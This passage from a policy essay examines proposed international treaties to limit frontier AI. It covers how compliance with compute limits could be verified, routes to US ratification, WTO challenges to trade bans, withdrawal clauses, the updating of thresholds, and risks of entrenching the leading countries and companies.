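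A related draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further. In the notes to *Article IX*, which covers verifying research limits, the drafters suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. In the site's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they describe themselves as not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

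Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse its powers to track researchers and centralise computing. They reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is strong for readers who, like them, take a 10% chance of extinction seriously, but weak for those who think superintelligence is far away. They accept that the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency.

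### What inspectors could find

The political chances of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others comply, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led from Oxford. Diplomats have faced this problem before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of yearly inspections on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

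For AI, large training runs are the easiest thing to detect. An H100, a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The time a training run takes is then roughly

training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

A data centre with 1,000 H100s, the size at which Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. MIRI's draft treaty allows only 16 such chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is a good barrier to the training runs the draft forbids. But they would pass 10²² FLOP, where the draft requires approval, in 18 days, and inspectors would probably never notice.

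Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into chips. Records and satellites are better at finding a data centre than at showing what it does. Scher and colleagues would therefore locate existing chips and keep inspectors on site until tamper-resistant devices are ready.

Research is harder to monitor than large training runs because it needs far less equipment. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. They expect monitoring to be easier because few people have the necessary skills, but their estimate of thousands or tens of thousands is still a lot of people to watch. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI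 in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The claim is most convincing for large training runs and for release, and least convincing for research ideas.

Certification would still involve sharing sensitive information, because auditors cannot judge whether a regulator does its job without knowing something about the companies it regulates. Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA, which began using intelligence from national governments after its inspectors missed secret sites in Iraq. The agency limited access to a few employees and checked the material independently. Trager and colleagues expect such precautions to help, but not to persuade frontier countries to share everything.

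### From signature to statute

An American president who wanted a frontier AI agreement would have three main ways to join it:

| Route | Approval in Congress | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | The Chemical Weapons Convention passed by 74 votes to 26 in 1997; the nuclear test ban failed in 1999 with 48 in favour |
| Agreement approved by statute or joint resolution | A majority in both houses, though opponents in the Senate can often force a 60-vote hurdle | The first limits on American and Soviet missiles, in 1972 |
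| Executive agreement | None | The Paris climate agreement, in 2016 |

A treaty looks unachievable for now. In September 2026, 17 Democratic senators asked President Trump to seek common testing rules with China and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), but a treaty would need 67 votes with all 100 senators present. An executive agreement is much easier to make, but a president can't use one to impose new licensing duties on companies without a statute authorising them. Having both houses of Congress approve the agreement seems best, because they could pass the domestic law at the same time.

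The wording of the national law that implements a treaty can badly weaken it. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories. Other countries could do the same. An AI statute with similar exceptions might let American officials keep foreign inspectors out of the laboratories that worried them. A treaty should therefore list the powers that each country's law must contain, and certifiers should read the exceptions as carefully as the duties.

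Congress would also have to decide whether the statute implementing the treaty overrides state laws. If the treaty set a minimum standard and the statute let states exceed it, California could keep SB 53. If the statute overrode state law, a weak treaty might leave Californians with less protection than they have today.

A September bill from Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). MIRI's plan would need something like that department, but a permanent ban would not match its treaty, because MIRI wants to lift the restrictions once the danger has passed.

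In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and a determined leadership could probably get a matching law passed quickly. Foreign governments would find it harder to learn whether officials applied the law to a favoured company or a military laboratory.

### Trade bans and the WTO

An uncertified country could challenge the trade bans at the WTO. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably survive. WTO rules let members restrict trade to protect human life or health if the measure is necessary and not disguised protectionism. Judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much trade it blocks, and whether a milder measure would achieve the same aim.

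The best precedent is a WTO dispute over shrimp imports. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from shrimp nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how it was applied. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, had negotiated seriously with only some exporters, and had excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat came from an uncertified country. It then began to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and opened talks with the other exporters, and the judges upheld the revised ban in 2001.

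An AI certification scheme would therefore be easier to defend legally if it accepted different laws that achieve similar results and invited every country to join. It should perhaps also let a careful developer in an uncertified country apply for its own certification. That would weaken the pressure on the developer's government, but without this option a complete ban might fail the test of whether a milder measure would be enough.

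Governments might prefer to invoke the security exception, under which a country may take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on transit, a WTO panel ruled that panels may still check whether the conditions for the exception exist, such as a war or another emergency in international relations. Panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, but the United States doesn't accept that they can review such decisions. A certification scheme meant to last for decades doesn't look much like an emergency measure, so the health exception is the safer basis.

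WTO rules are unlikely to stop a powerful country from banning uncertified AI models, because the WTO's Appellate Body no longer works. Smaller members of an AI treaty have more to fear from retaliation. If Canada banned uncertified American models, the United States could impose tariffs long before a WTO panel issued its report.

### Leaving the treaty

States usually want a way out before they agree to go in. In a paper from July 2026, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier agreements and found that none sets specific conditions under which it ends because it has done its job. They mostly regulate how a country may leave early:

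| Agreement | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits on warships ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many members don't recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year | The United States left in 2020, rejoined and left again in 2026 |

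Finke proposes that an AI limit should last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which it would be safe to relax the limit. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Countries wouldn't have to settle now what counts as safe, but a government that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposal and refuse the extension. Continuing the limit by default would remove the incentive to do this, but would also make countries more reluctant to join.

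A member could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest builders took about that long to build a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. About 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had a longer notice period. Four months would also be uncomfortably short if the United States or China left, since either could have prepared before giving notice.

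Without an exit clause, a country that wanted to leave would have to rely on general treaty law, which lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that sudden progress by an outsider might qualify. However, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and a treaty full of measures against outsiders would be good evidence that they had foreseen such progress.

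National law can make leaving a treaty slower. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress, but a president can't repeal a statute. If Congress had put the treaty limit on AI training into a statute that didn't depend on the treaty, American companies would remain bound after the president withdrew. Congress might hesitate to do this, because the statute would also bind American companies if China withdrew.

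### Would a treaty freeze the rules?

Numbers written into a treaty, such as compute thresholds, soon go out of date, but a treaty can let its members update them by vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change then binds every member without further ratification. Aviation's technical standards also change by vote, although a country may declare that it will follow a different rule.

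Scholefield and colleagues discuss framework conventions, which set general duties first and leave details to later protocols. The climate precedent isn't encouraging for a fast-moving technology, because countries adopted the framework convention on climate change in 1992 and its first binding emissions targets didn't take effect until 2005.

Quick updates to an international standard may not take effect in national law. In 2006 an American appeals court refused to enforce a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's members about a pesticide, because Congress had not made such decisions law. An AI statute would need to tell the national regulator what to do when the international standard changes. It could require the regulator to adopt each new standard within, say, 90 days or publish its reasons for refusing.

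### Would it entrench the leaders?

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to sharply restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Scher and colleagues, however, list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Both could be right at different times. If existing models stayed in use and nobody could train a larger one, the country with the best models when the agreement was signed would keep an advantage. That advantage would shrink as chips and methods stopped improving its models faster than other countries' models, and it would disappear if the country had to share access.

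Shared access would also make the treaty fairer to countries without frontier developers. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and Scholefield and colleagues consider shared benefits and trade the most promising incentives. Fairness also depends on who sits on the governing body. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology at the time, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI. Under that rule, China could be sure of a seat and a newcomer could earn one, but countries that only use the technology, such as Kenya, would still need seats reserved for them.

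Companies could also entrench themselves, since a licence costs a small developer proportionally more. A high threshold limits this problem, but if the threshold has to be lowered to stay effective, it will cover more small companies and universities.

### Cheating and staying out

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the hypothetical two-country race described earlier, restraint was rational only if both governments thought the danger was great and trusted each other to hold back. A treaty's penalties therefore matter most when governments are only moderately worried, which is also when they are least likely to agree to harsh ones.

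A treaty can't impose duties on a country that hasn't accepted it. Members may refuse to sell such a country chips or buy its products. If that fails, Scher and colleagues would let members disrupt a dangerous project. But an agreement between members couldn't make an attack on a non-member's data centre lawful, because the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Even if the United States and China, which both hold vetoes, led the coalition, Russia, Britain or France could still block a resolution authorising force.
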